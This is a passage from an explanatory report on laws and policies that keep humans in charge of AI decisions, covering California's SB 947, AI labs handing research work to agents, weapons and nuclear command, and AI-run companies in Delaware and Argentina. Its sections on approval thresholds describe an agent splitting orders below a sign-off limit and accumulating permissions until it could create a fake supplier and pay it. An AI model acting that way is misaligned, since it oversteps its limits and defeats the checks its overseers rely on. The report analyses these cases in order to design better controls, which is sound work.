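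Newsom signed a successor, SB 947, on September 30, 2026, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when firing or disciplining an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human corroborate the decision, using the system's own data or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the human cannot corroborate the system's output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on such a system and that a human reviewed the decision.

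The new law, SB 947, is narrower than the California Legislature's earlier *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025). SB 7 also protected independent contractors and required employers to tell workers about a system before using it. It required the human reviewer to gather any other relevant information, whereas SB 947 lets the reviewer rely on the data the system used. If that data is wrong, the reviewer may confirm the system's mistake. But SB 947 is stricter when the reviewer rejects an output, because SB 7 did not expressly forbid employers from using it anyway.

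The legislature also dropped a provision that would have let workers sue for damages, as successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce the law instead. The basic penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $60 for an hour of a manager's time, an employer who considers only that penalty saves money by skipping the review whenever the chance of being caught is below 12%. Courts can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which gives larger employers more reason to comply.

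Much will depend on the word "primarily". An employer who denies relying primarily on the system need not corroborate the decision or send the notice, so the employee may never learn that the system was involved. But if the state sues and shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That should discourage unsupported denials, at least in cases that reach court.

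Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they backed, but Governor Newsom vetoed two that would have protected health care workers (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of its compliance costs and possible penalties (Xinhua, 2026, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*).

SB 947 would probably have covered Luna's recommendation to fire the employee who had been late at Andon Market, and the lab's staff could easily have corroborated it from the shift records. The law would not have covered Luna's hiring decisions or ordinary schedule changes, although losing half their shifts could hurt an employee more than a formal warning would.

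### How much AI companies have handed to their agents

None of these laws was written for a company whose agents help to build the next generation of AI. Pistillo and colleagues call the delegation of such work "handoff". It is complete when agents develop their own successors and no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorizes any of the work. They divide it into three components:

1. *Work execution* includes writing research code and preparing training data.
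2. *Review* means checking agents' work and monitoring their behaviour.
3. *Decision-making* includes direction-setting, which is choosing what to investigate and which experiments to run, and authorization, which is approving decisions with severe or hard-to-reverse effects.

Organisations have delegated execution to AI more than any other part of their work. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday.

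Decision-making is the least automated part of the work, but agents are taking on more of the tasks around it. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This means Claude did most of a task from a general request, while people supervised, corrected its course and approved the results. The figure doesn't measure the share of decisions Claude makes, and Anthropic says Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. But someone who used to choose each step may now see only the request and the result.

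Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week. That is one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million records. People review about 50 of the flagged records, which is one in 2,000 of those flagged and at most 0.0001% of the total.

This percentage counts only dedicated safety reviews, and Anthropic's figures come from its most-used internal platform. Engineers presumably look at much more of the agents' work while doing their own. Both companies chose what to report and how to measure it. The figures are good evidence that people do not check most agent activity for safety, but weaker evidence about who makes the important decisions.

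Companies have a strong incentive to remove the remaining human steps, because agents spend much of their time waiting for people. Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect full handoff between 2027 and 2028.

### Which decisions should AI companies reserve?

Pistillo and colleagues suggest a set of decisions that governments could use as a starting point for a standard list:

- approving an expensive training run
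- scaling up experiments
- deploying a model, inside the company or outside it
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- choosing which version of a model to continue developing
- approving, delaying or pausing development or deployment on safety grounds
- retiring or replacing a model

Elsewhere they add shutting down agents or training runs. The list relies mostly on irreversibility and on changes to the AI's own powers, the two tests that Annex III and SB 947 use least. Some items still need a threshold, because researchers scale up experiments all the time and senior staff could hardly approve each one. Reserving all shutdowns for humans is also questionable, since people may be too slow in an emergency. It would often be safer to let automated controls stop an agent but allow only a person to restart it.

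The report proposes that the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) develop a disclosure standard. It does not ask governments to impose the list. On authorization, companies would disclose which decisions they reserve for humans, how they make sure the approvers form their own judgment, and any reserved decisions that an agent made anyway.

The first disclosure would take little effort and would let outsiders compare companies, though a company could look careful by reserving decisions that seldom arise. The third depends on the company noticing that an agent has overstepped. The second is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because the report suggests measuring it with planted errors. The company would mix flawed proposals in with real ones and report how many the approvers overrode. US airports test screeners similarly, by adding images of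 fictitious weapons to X-ray scans. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably overstate how well people do, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

They propose similar measures for the other parts of handoff. For review, companies would report the share of planted flaws that both monitors and human reviewers miss, and how long people take to review and fix a flagged problem. For direction-setting, they would report how autonomously agents work on each type of task and how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking. Government or independent assessors would check the reports.

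### What the companies say they reserve

Anthropic and OpenAI still leave major decisions to people. Pistillo and colleagues report that senior staff and safety committees make the consequential go/no-go decisions, and that people set the broad direction of research. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group advises company leaders on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the leaders decide. But rules like this mainly specify which people decide, and do not clearly commit the company to keeping the decision with a person as its agents improve.

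Anthropic has said it is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take over more research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it has not said which decisions. They also found it unclear what other leading companies would commit to reserving for humans, no matter how capable their agents become.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements protect people's power to stop a model, but they do not specify which of its proposals need a manager's approval. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans a revised version to guide development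 from 2027.

### Forty orders of $90,000

Suppose a firm requires human sign-off on every order above $100,000. An agent would need approval to place one order for $3.6 million, but it could spend the same amount without review by placing forty orders of $90,000. Lowering the limit to $50,000 would not prevent this, because the agent could place eighty orders of $45,000.

An agent may place many orders below the approval limit without trying to deceive anyone. It may have learned that small orders go through faster, or forty warehouses may each need a $90,000 machine. With a limit of T dollars per order and n orders, the unreviewed total can reach almost n × T. An agent can negotiate forty contracts in minutes, whereas a human buyer would need weeks, and a colleague might ask what was going on.

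Some existing laws address the splitting of transactions to stay below a threshold. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must add together multiple transactions by the same person on the same day if they know about them. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. EU procurement law also forbids public bodies from splitting a contract to avoid its rules. But bans on deliberate splitting require proof of intent, which may be hard to establish for an AI agent. Adding up the amounts automatically avoids the need for that proof.

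The firm then has to choose which orders to add together. A limit of $100,000 per supplier per month would stop a second $90,000 order to the same supplier that month, but allow forty such orders to forty different suppliers. Adding up all orders for the same project would catch those too, unless the agent decides which project each order belongs to.

A cap on all unreviewed spending is harder to avoid. If the firm's agents can together spend $1 million a month without approval, the first eleven orders, totaling $990,000, go through, and the twelfth needs a person's approval. However the agents divide their orders, they cannot commit more than $1 million unreviewed. But once they reach the cap, even an order for printer paper has to wait for approval, unless the firm sets aside a small allowance for routine purchases.

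The cap has to cover all the agents together. If each of forty agents had its own $100,000 allowance, each could place one of the orders. The resource measure in Pistillo and colleagues therefore counts what agents can use "alone or in groups able to coordinate".

Random checks can help with orders below the limit. If a person reviews one in ten, she has about a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) of seeing at least one of the forty orders. But she may find nothing wrong with it, because a $90,000 order can be sensible on its own, so she needs to see the running total as well.

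### Harm from many small decisions

Harms that are harder to add up than money can also build up from decisions that are each too small to reserve for humans. Suppose an agent screens job applications and wrongly rejects 2% of 50,000 qualified applicants, or 1,000 people. A manager who looked at any one of those rejections might find it reasonable. She would learn more by approving the screening rule in advance and checking the results for the whole group, including whether the agent rejects women or older people more often.

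An agent's powers can grow in the same way. It may first get permission to read suppliers' emails, then to add new suppliers, then to change their bank details, and finally to make payments under $100,000. Each request may look harmless, but an agent with all four permissions could invent a supplier and pay it. Maker-checker controls exist to prevent that kind of combination. Whoever approves the fourth permission should see the full list of what the agent will be able to do.

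Totals can also mislead if they cover too much work. A company with 100 equally large research projects could report that AI leads 26% of the work if agents led 26% of the tasks in every project, or if they led every task in 26 projects and none in the rest. In the second case, people might know little about what was happening in those 26 projects. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to identify any line of research in which agents lead every task.

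Some harm builds up across many firms, so no single firm's approver can see it. If 1,000 landlords each let an agent raise rents by 2% more than they otherwise would have, each increase is small and easy to reverse, but tenants across a city pay more. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would also come from many separate choices, each made by a firm that replaces a few more workers. Requiring approval within each firm would do little about either problem, and a government would need figures from many firms to notice either one.

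## Must military commanders and public officials be human?

The law generally assumes that commanders and senior officials are human, but it does not always require them to make decisions personally. Under US policy, a weapon may choose its own targets once someone has activated it. In Germany, a computer may issue a tax assessment that no official has seen. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

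### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and it sets conditions for building such weapons. It does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported when the directive was released.

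A commander can exercise judgment before a weapon selects its targets. Suppose she sends a drone over a valley for two hours to attack any tank of a certain model. She has judged that only the enemy will have such tanks there during that time. The drone then selects which tanks to attack. It counts as autonomous because she specified a general class of target. If she had chosen a particular formation of tanks, the same drone would have been acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. In either case, it must stay within the time and area she intended, or else break off the attack or get further input from an operator.

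The directive does reserve approval of the weapon itself for senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

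Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive for leaving "human judgment" as ambiguous as it had been in the 2012 version. The term is vague so that it can cover different situations, since a ship's gun may have seconds to stop a missile while planners may have a week to study a building. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show that any given strike involved too little judgment. The British equivalent, "context-appropriate human involvement", is no more precise.

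The 2023 version is still current, but Congress may write its standard into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that includes the standard, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require systems to let operators intervene and to keep records of how they selected targets. Those records could be the most useful part, because investigators could use them after a bad strike to see what the software had proposed. The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would test the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. By mid-October the House had passed its own version of the act, while the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House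 and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 a week of UN-backed talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal, and activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular. The ordinary law of war still applies, and it requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

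### Who may launch a nuclear weapon?

Governments have gone further for nuclear weapons, although their commitments cover different things.

| Commitment | What stays under human control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | Policy that a later administration can replace |
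| UK policy on defence AI (2022) | Political control of British nuclear weapons | Policy that a later government can replace |
| Joint paper by the US, UK and France (2022) | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi (November 2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
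| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | The human actions needed to carry out a president's decision | Statute that declares a policy but sets no penalty |

The word "informing" makes a large difference. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, could not launch anything himself, but his job was to inform the people who could. He judged the report a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

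The joint paper by the US, UK and France would keep a human in a job like Petrov's, but the Biden–Xi statement would allow software to assess every warning as long as a president made the final decision. The difference may soon matter. The United States is modernizing its nuclear command systems, and AI could change how they process, verify and present information, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). A president with ten minutes and a single AI assessment might have little real authority over the decision, despite having full formal authority.

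Nobody has a good way to verify these promises. The New START treaty let American and Russian inspectors count each other's missiles and bombers, but it expired in February 2026 with no successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts. Software would be much harder to inspect than missiles. A country could change it an hour after the inspectors left, and no nuclear power is likely to show a rival how its command system works. Outsiders can look at indirect evidence, such as published procedures, exercises and the number of people who staff a command post. Congress can learn more about American systems through classified briefings, but these do little to reassure China.

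The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. One such safeguard might be to require two people to take a physical step that software cannot perform, just as the Air Force already requires two people to handle warheads.

The promises are partly self-enforcing, because few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war without them. The exception is a leader who fears dying before giving the order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation. By most accounts, if it detected an attack and lost contact with the leadership, it could pass launch authority to a crew in a bunker, who would still make the final decision.

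The Senate committee's draft would go further than section 1638 by banning the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still allow AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit.

### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 showed how fast human-led targeting can now move. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help find and select targets, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, so twenty teams sharing the work around the clock would each have had about 29 minutes per target.

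This arithmetic does not prove that anyone rushed, because militaries prepare target lists long before a war. Officers may have approved many of the first day's targets weeks or months earlier. But early approval is also risky, because a building's use can change before the strike.

One strike in the campaign, which used Maven, hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. These facts are established, but the cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). It is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school as a target, merely passed on an old database entry, or played no part in its selection.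 It is also unclear what the person who approved the strike looked at.

These possibilities call for different remedies. If the system misread a recent image, better software or a slower review might have saved the children. If the entry was years old and everyone trusted it, an extra officer reading the same entry would have added little, as with the paperwork at Minot, and someone would have had to look at a current picture of the building. If officers received warnings and ignored them, it was largely a failure of command.

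Directive 3000.09 would have had little effect in any of these cases. It applies only to weapons, so it probably excludes software that only analyses intelligence. Even if Maven counted as part of a weapon system, that system would be semi-autonomous, and so exempt from senior review, because a human chooses from the targets Maven finds and ranks.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab, The Next Web reported.

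Anthropic was by then in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

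### Can an official let a computer decide?

Civil government has a stricter starting rule, under which an official given a power by statute must normally exercise it personally unless the law allows delegation. Courts have long made an exception for ministers, who could not make every decision themselves. In the British case *Carltona* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that civil servants may act in a minister's name because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. Whether that reasoning extends to an AI agent is unsettled. An agent could act under a minister's responsibility as a clerk does, but the judges assumed that ministers would choose suitably senior people for important work.

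Officials must also form their own judgment. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The housing minister had the power to permit it, but his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. An English court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An official who always adopted an AI agent's recommendation would be open to the same challenge, if the applicant could prove it. The company in *Lavender* could prove it easily because the housing minister had described his policy in the refusal letter.

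The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows that requiring a human decision can hurt citizens. Pintarich owed tax and interest. An officer entered details into a template that produced a letter offering to settle for about A$839,000, interest included. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later said the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, as well as some outward sign of it. The officer had never concluded that the office should waive the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must adapt to automation. He warned that otherwise an agency could disown what its systems had told people.

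The dissent's position seems fairer, since Pintarich could not have known what the officer was thinking. The majority's rule also becomes harder to apply as an agency automates more, because fewer of its letters will state a conclusion that a human reached. Legislatures can avoid the problem. Australia's *Migration Act*, for example, lets the minister arrange for computers to make certain decisions and treats them as the minister's own. Those decisions then bind the government even if no human considered the case.

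Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a fully automated decision if another legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. A computer may therefore apply a tax rate to an income, but this section would not let it decide whether a noisy bar deserves a late licence. German tax offices issue many assessments automatically under a separate statute, which requires them to have officials examine some returns, including a random sample.

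The German test is more precise than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it depends only on how much freedom the law leaves the official. A rule can leave no freedom and still be hard to apply. For example, if a taxpayer may deduct the cost of a room used almost entirely for work, someone has to find out how she uses the room. The legislature can also make exceptions to section 35a, because it is an ordinary statute.

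### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them completely free of corruption.

Diella is not legally a minister. Under Albania's constitution, only people who could stand for parliament can hold the post, and software cannot stand. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so any power it exercises is legally his. Like VITAL, the investment program with a seat on a Hong Kong fund's board, Diella could still have influence if the people around it agreed to follow its recommendations.

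Rama argues that Diella, being software, won't favour relatives or take bribes. But the people who write its instructions, choose its data and draft the tender requirements might. A company that wanted to fix a tender would have to corrupt one of them instead of the official who used to choose the winner. Corruption could become easier to detect if Diella scores bids by published criteria and keeps a record. Otherwise, Albania may mainly have moved the decision to technicians whose names the public doesn't know.

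### What command adds to company office

A human military commander, like a human company officer, can be formally responsible for far more than she could examine. The two roles differ in how severe the penalties are and in what the law expects the person to know.

A military commander can go to prison for crimes she did not order, while a careless Delaware director seldom pays anything. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a commander is liable if her forces commit crimes that she knew or should have known about and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a more demanding standard than the *Caremark* test for directors, which requires bad faith. The United States has not joined the court, but its own military law punishes soldiers for war crimes.

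The chain of command also contains many people who can refuse orders. A company can usually fire and replace an employee who refuses, but soldiers have a duty to disobey a plainly unlawful order, which is one of the obstacles to a coup. The military would lose this check if AI agents replaced the soldiers, even if a human general stayed in command.

Neither system deals well with honest mistakes. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building the Taliban had seized. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime, because it found they had not known they were firing at a hospital. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but attacking them by mistake usually is not. An AI system that mislabels a building with high confidence could therefore protect the officer who relied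 on it, much as a monitoring system that keeps bad news from a board protects the board.

Command responsibility has a further gap, since Article 28 makes commanders liable for crimes by their forces, but the law does not treat an AI agent as a person who can commit a crime. A commander who ignores a soldier shooting prisoners can be guilty too, but if an autonomous weapon kills people who are trying to surrender, there may be no underlying crime for her to have prevented. Prosecutors would have to show that she committed a crime herself, for instance by using a weapon she knew could not recognize surrender. A legislature could close the gap by making it an offence to deploy such a weapon recklessly, even if no subordinate broke the law.

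## How would firms run mainly by AI be licensed or registered?

A draft law in Delaware would let AI-run firms operate for up to two years if a state committee admitted them. Argentina's government wants to let them register much like any other company, while a rival Argentine bill would require each one to name a resident human who is responsible for its software. The proposals also differ over who pays when such a firm causes harm and who can shut it down.

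### Delaware's AI company

In July 2025 Delaware's governor signed a resolution to develop an AI "sandbox", a supervised trial in which a state relaxes some of its rules for selected firms, according to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). A draft bill followed on June 2, 2026, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which would create a new legal form called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature by November 19, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. Because the draft imposes a tax, it needs a three-fifths vote in each house.

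The draft requires an AIC to have exactly one owner, called the member, and one manager, which must be an AI agent. This is the opposite of a rule requiring human officers. If an AIC loses its agent, the member runs the business and has 30 days to appoint another. If the member does not, a court may dissolve the AIC.

The draft defines an agent as software that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". Read literally, this might exclude an agent whose owner checks its decisions every day, though the drafters probably wanted to separate agents from ordinary software. The draft also bars the company's operating agreement from changing the section that puts the agent in charge, so it is unclear whether an owner could insist on approving every contract above $100,000. Adding a sentence that explicitly allows this would remove an obstacle to human sign-off.

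### Getting in

A committee with ten voting members would decide which firms to admit. Its members would be the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice, the chair of the state's AI commission, two lawyers, two people with AI experience, and two people the secretary of state chooses. The secretary would chair the committee and would also administer the program, personally or through a deputy.

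Applicants must describe their business, its risks to the public, the state rules they want the committee to waive, and how they would wind the business down. They must also swear that they have the "technical and operational ability" to terminate the agent. The draft does not require them to prove this, but the committee can ask for more information and could reasonably demand to see the agent switched off mid-transaction.

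The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and nobody can appeal its decision to a court. The committee can't waive criminal or consumer protection law, and each state agency can veto a waiver of the rules it enforces. A similar veto might have given Utah's medical board a say in the Doctronic pilot.

An admitted firm has 24 months to complete its test. The program ends after 30 months, so a firm admitted in the tenth month would presumably get only 20. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC has to disclose that it is a temporary test and that Delaware does not endorse it, and it has to say where to complain. It may not engage in banking.

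The definitions also limit whom an AIC may trade with. It may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and an entity "does not include an individual". An AIC could therefore sell to companies but not to people, which would rule out a gift shop like Andon Market. This may be a drafting mistake, because elsewhere the draft allows for consumer complaints from trading partners. If it is deliberate, it is one of the strongest safeguards in the draft.

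The chapter on AICs lets an individual be an AIC's member (its owner), but the chapter on the sandbox admits only entities formed in Delaware, so every owner during the trial would be a company or similar entity. Under the draft, the humans involved would be a representative of that owner and a contact for the committee. One AIC cannot be the member of another, but nothing in the draft expressly stops an AIC from owning an LLC that owns a second AIC, so the committee would have to notice such an arrangement and refuse it.

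### What the owner decides

The draft leaves these matters to the member:

- the AIC's purpose, which its founding certificate must describe in reasonable detail
- official filings, which the member signs under penalty of perjury
- the choice of agent, and changes to its structure, abilities and training
- lawsuits to enforce the AIC's rights
- selling or closing the company

The agent does everything else, including buying, pricing and signing contracts. Either the agent or the member can decide to pay money out to the member. The draft's principal author, the lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, indicated to Spotlight Delaware that agents might also file lawsuits, but under the June text only the member can start one in the AIC's name.

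Owning an AIC as its member does not give a person or company the power to act for it, so an owner cannot simply cancel a contract they dislike. The owner can retrain the agent, replace it or close the company. These are broad measures for dealing with one bad purchase, and they work only if the owner finds out about it.

The main aid to finding out what an agent has done is a rule that it must document every action in a signed record. An electronic mark counts as a signature. The member may read any record and must keep those about the test for at least two years after it ends. An agent that takes 40 actions a day will produce 14,600 records a year. Investigators could use them to reconstruct a disaster, but the records will not prevent one unless somebody reads them in time. An agent that misunderstands a contract will also record its misunderstanding as the reason for signing. The sandbox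 chapter partly solves this by counting everything the agent receives or produces as a record, so an investigator could compare the contract with what the agent wrote about it.

Software may have no state of mind for a court to find, so the draft presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and the consequences that a prudent person would have foreseen. An AIC could hardly plead ignorance under this rule, since a model trained on millions of documents can derive many facts that nothing prompted it to consider. But these presumptions cover only the agent and the company, and the owner's liability depends largely on what the owner knew or should have known.

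### Who pays when the agent makes a mistake

Each AIC must be "adequately capitalized". It must be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, and have enough capital for its line of work. Its assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum that the secretary of state sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or near-cash assets.

Suppose the minimum is $250,000. An AIC that arranges freight for manufacturers has assets of $1 million and debts of $600,000, so it exceeds the minimum by $150,000. Its agent then sends a refrigerated shipment to the wrong port, and the AIC owes a customer $2 million. Its debts are now $2.6 million, $1.6 million more than its assets.

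The draft is inconsistent about who bears that loss. Section 81-303 protects members from an AIC's debts much as LLC law protects owners, and it bars some of the usual arguments for reaching the owner if the AIC was adequately capitalized when it made the mistake. Under that section, the customer and the other creditors would not be paid in full. But section 81-402 requires the member to contribute whatever is needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and section 81-403 lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, these two sections would require the member to contribute more than $1.85 million, enough to pay everyone and restore the minimum, which would leave very little of the member's limited liability.

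Zeberkiewicz compared the owner's protection to that of an LLC, so a court would probably look for a narrower reading of the duty to pay in. The customer could still argue that $400,000 of net assets was never enough capital for a business that could lose $2 million in a day. The legislature ought to settle this question, because it determines how much the owner could lose from a careless agent.

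The member is liable in any case if it used the AIC for fraud or for a legal violation that it knew or should have known about. It is also liable if it allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Owners therefore have a reason to describe the purpose as broadly as the committee will accept.

An AIC may not pay its member if the payment would leave it short of capital, but the member is personally liable for an improper payment only if it knew the payment broke the rule. Oddly, this means an owner who reads the accounts is more exposed to this liability than one who leaves them to the agent.

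### Selling and closing an AIC

An owner can sell an AIC only as a whole, to a buyer who would qualify as a member, and must update the operating agreement and the founding certificate. The buyer takes on all the seller's obligations, and a sale that breaks these rules is void. The section on sales does not mention the committee, although the committee admitted the firm partly because the first owner understood the agent and had a plan for stopping it. The committee could argue that only an approved applicant may own an AIC during the trial, but the draft would be safer if it required the committee to approve the buyer.

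If the member dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt and nobody has replaced it, the AIC dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot override this rule. This rules out a version of Bayern's zero-member LLC, in which the last owner leaves and the software keeps running the company.

The secretary of state can suspend a firm at once and order its AIC dissolved. The secretary needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the firm has broken the law or is about to, has strayed from its purpose, or has harmed the state's interests. The firm can appeal only to the committee, which the secretary chairs. This speed is useful when an agent is quickly doing damage, but it gives little protection to a firm that the secretary closes by mistake. The Court of Chancery can also dissolve an AIC for cause at the request of a creditor, the attorney general or the secretary.

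The member then winds up the business. Creditors who receive a notice have at least 120 days to claim, and others can have up to three years to sue after a published notice. If the AIC has already handed its remaining assets to the member, creditors can recover no more than the member received after the dissolution.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on May 29, 2026 to replace the 1972 companies law, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. El Cronista reported that the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, had talked of a country with 50 million Argentines and 500 million AI agents that paid their taxes there. The bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), keeps more humans in companies than suggested by much of the coverage, which described companies without them.

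Article 14 covers any company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other "human resources" for ordinary operations. Such a company must state this in its articles and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause. Article 14 does not require a committee's permission, a minimum amount of capital, a log of the agent's actions or an end date.

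An automated company can take any of the usual legal forms, and under article 88 "human or legal persons" administer a company. If the administrator is a company, it must appoint one human to do the job and is liable alongside that person for their actions. An AI agent could therefore make all the company's decisions but not serve as its administrator. However, a founder might argue that article 88 is optional, because article 2 lets founders depart from any of the bill's rules that aren't mandatory and requires courts to treat a rule as optional when in doubt. Nothing in article 14 rules out that argument.

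The bill goes further for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose rules are written into software, often on a blockchain, and whose members usually hold digital tokens. Software could make some or all of a DAO's decisions. Article 260 requires a DAO to have at least one human legal representative, who acts for it whenever an act "requires human intervention". The representative is not an administrator. She can sign what software cannot, but the article does not entitle her to approve or stop the DAO's other decisions.

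She is liable only for deliberate harm, abuse of her powers, or breaking the law, the DAO's rules or her instructions. The founder, whom the bill calls the promoter, has unlimited liability for debts from setting up the DAO, such as the programmers' bills. Once the DAO is registered, it takes over those debts and the promoter no longer owes them. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes a human "on the hook for its debts", but the promoter's liability has normally ended by the time the DAO has customers it could harm.

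The bill is stricter about who owns a DAO. The software must link each token to an identified holder, and the registry can strike off a DAO that fails to do this. If money-laundering rules require a DAO to register with the financial intelligence agency, one of its human representatives must serve as compliance officer. Inspectors need a court order to look at parts of the software that are trade secrets, which might include how the DAO makes decisions.

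Sturzenegger told senators in June that there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill met objections over liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). It then stalled until the government revived the committee debate in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). Experts were still giving the committee conflicting advice on August 19 (La Prensa, 2026, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*). The senate of Corrientes province raised an objection unrelated to AI, that the bill's rules on company registries could intrude on provincial powers (Senado de Corrientes, *Resolución Nº 14*).

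### A resident human who answers for the software

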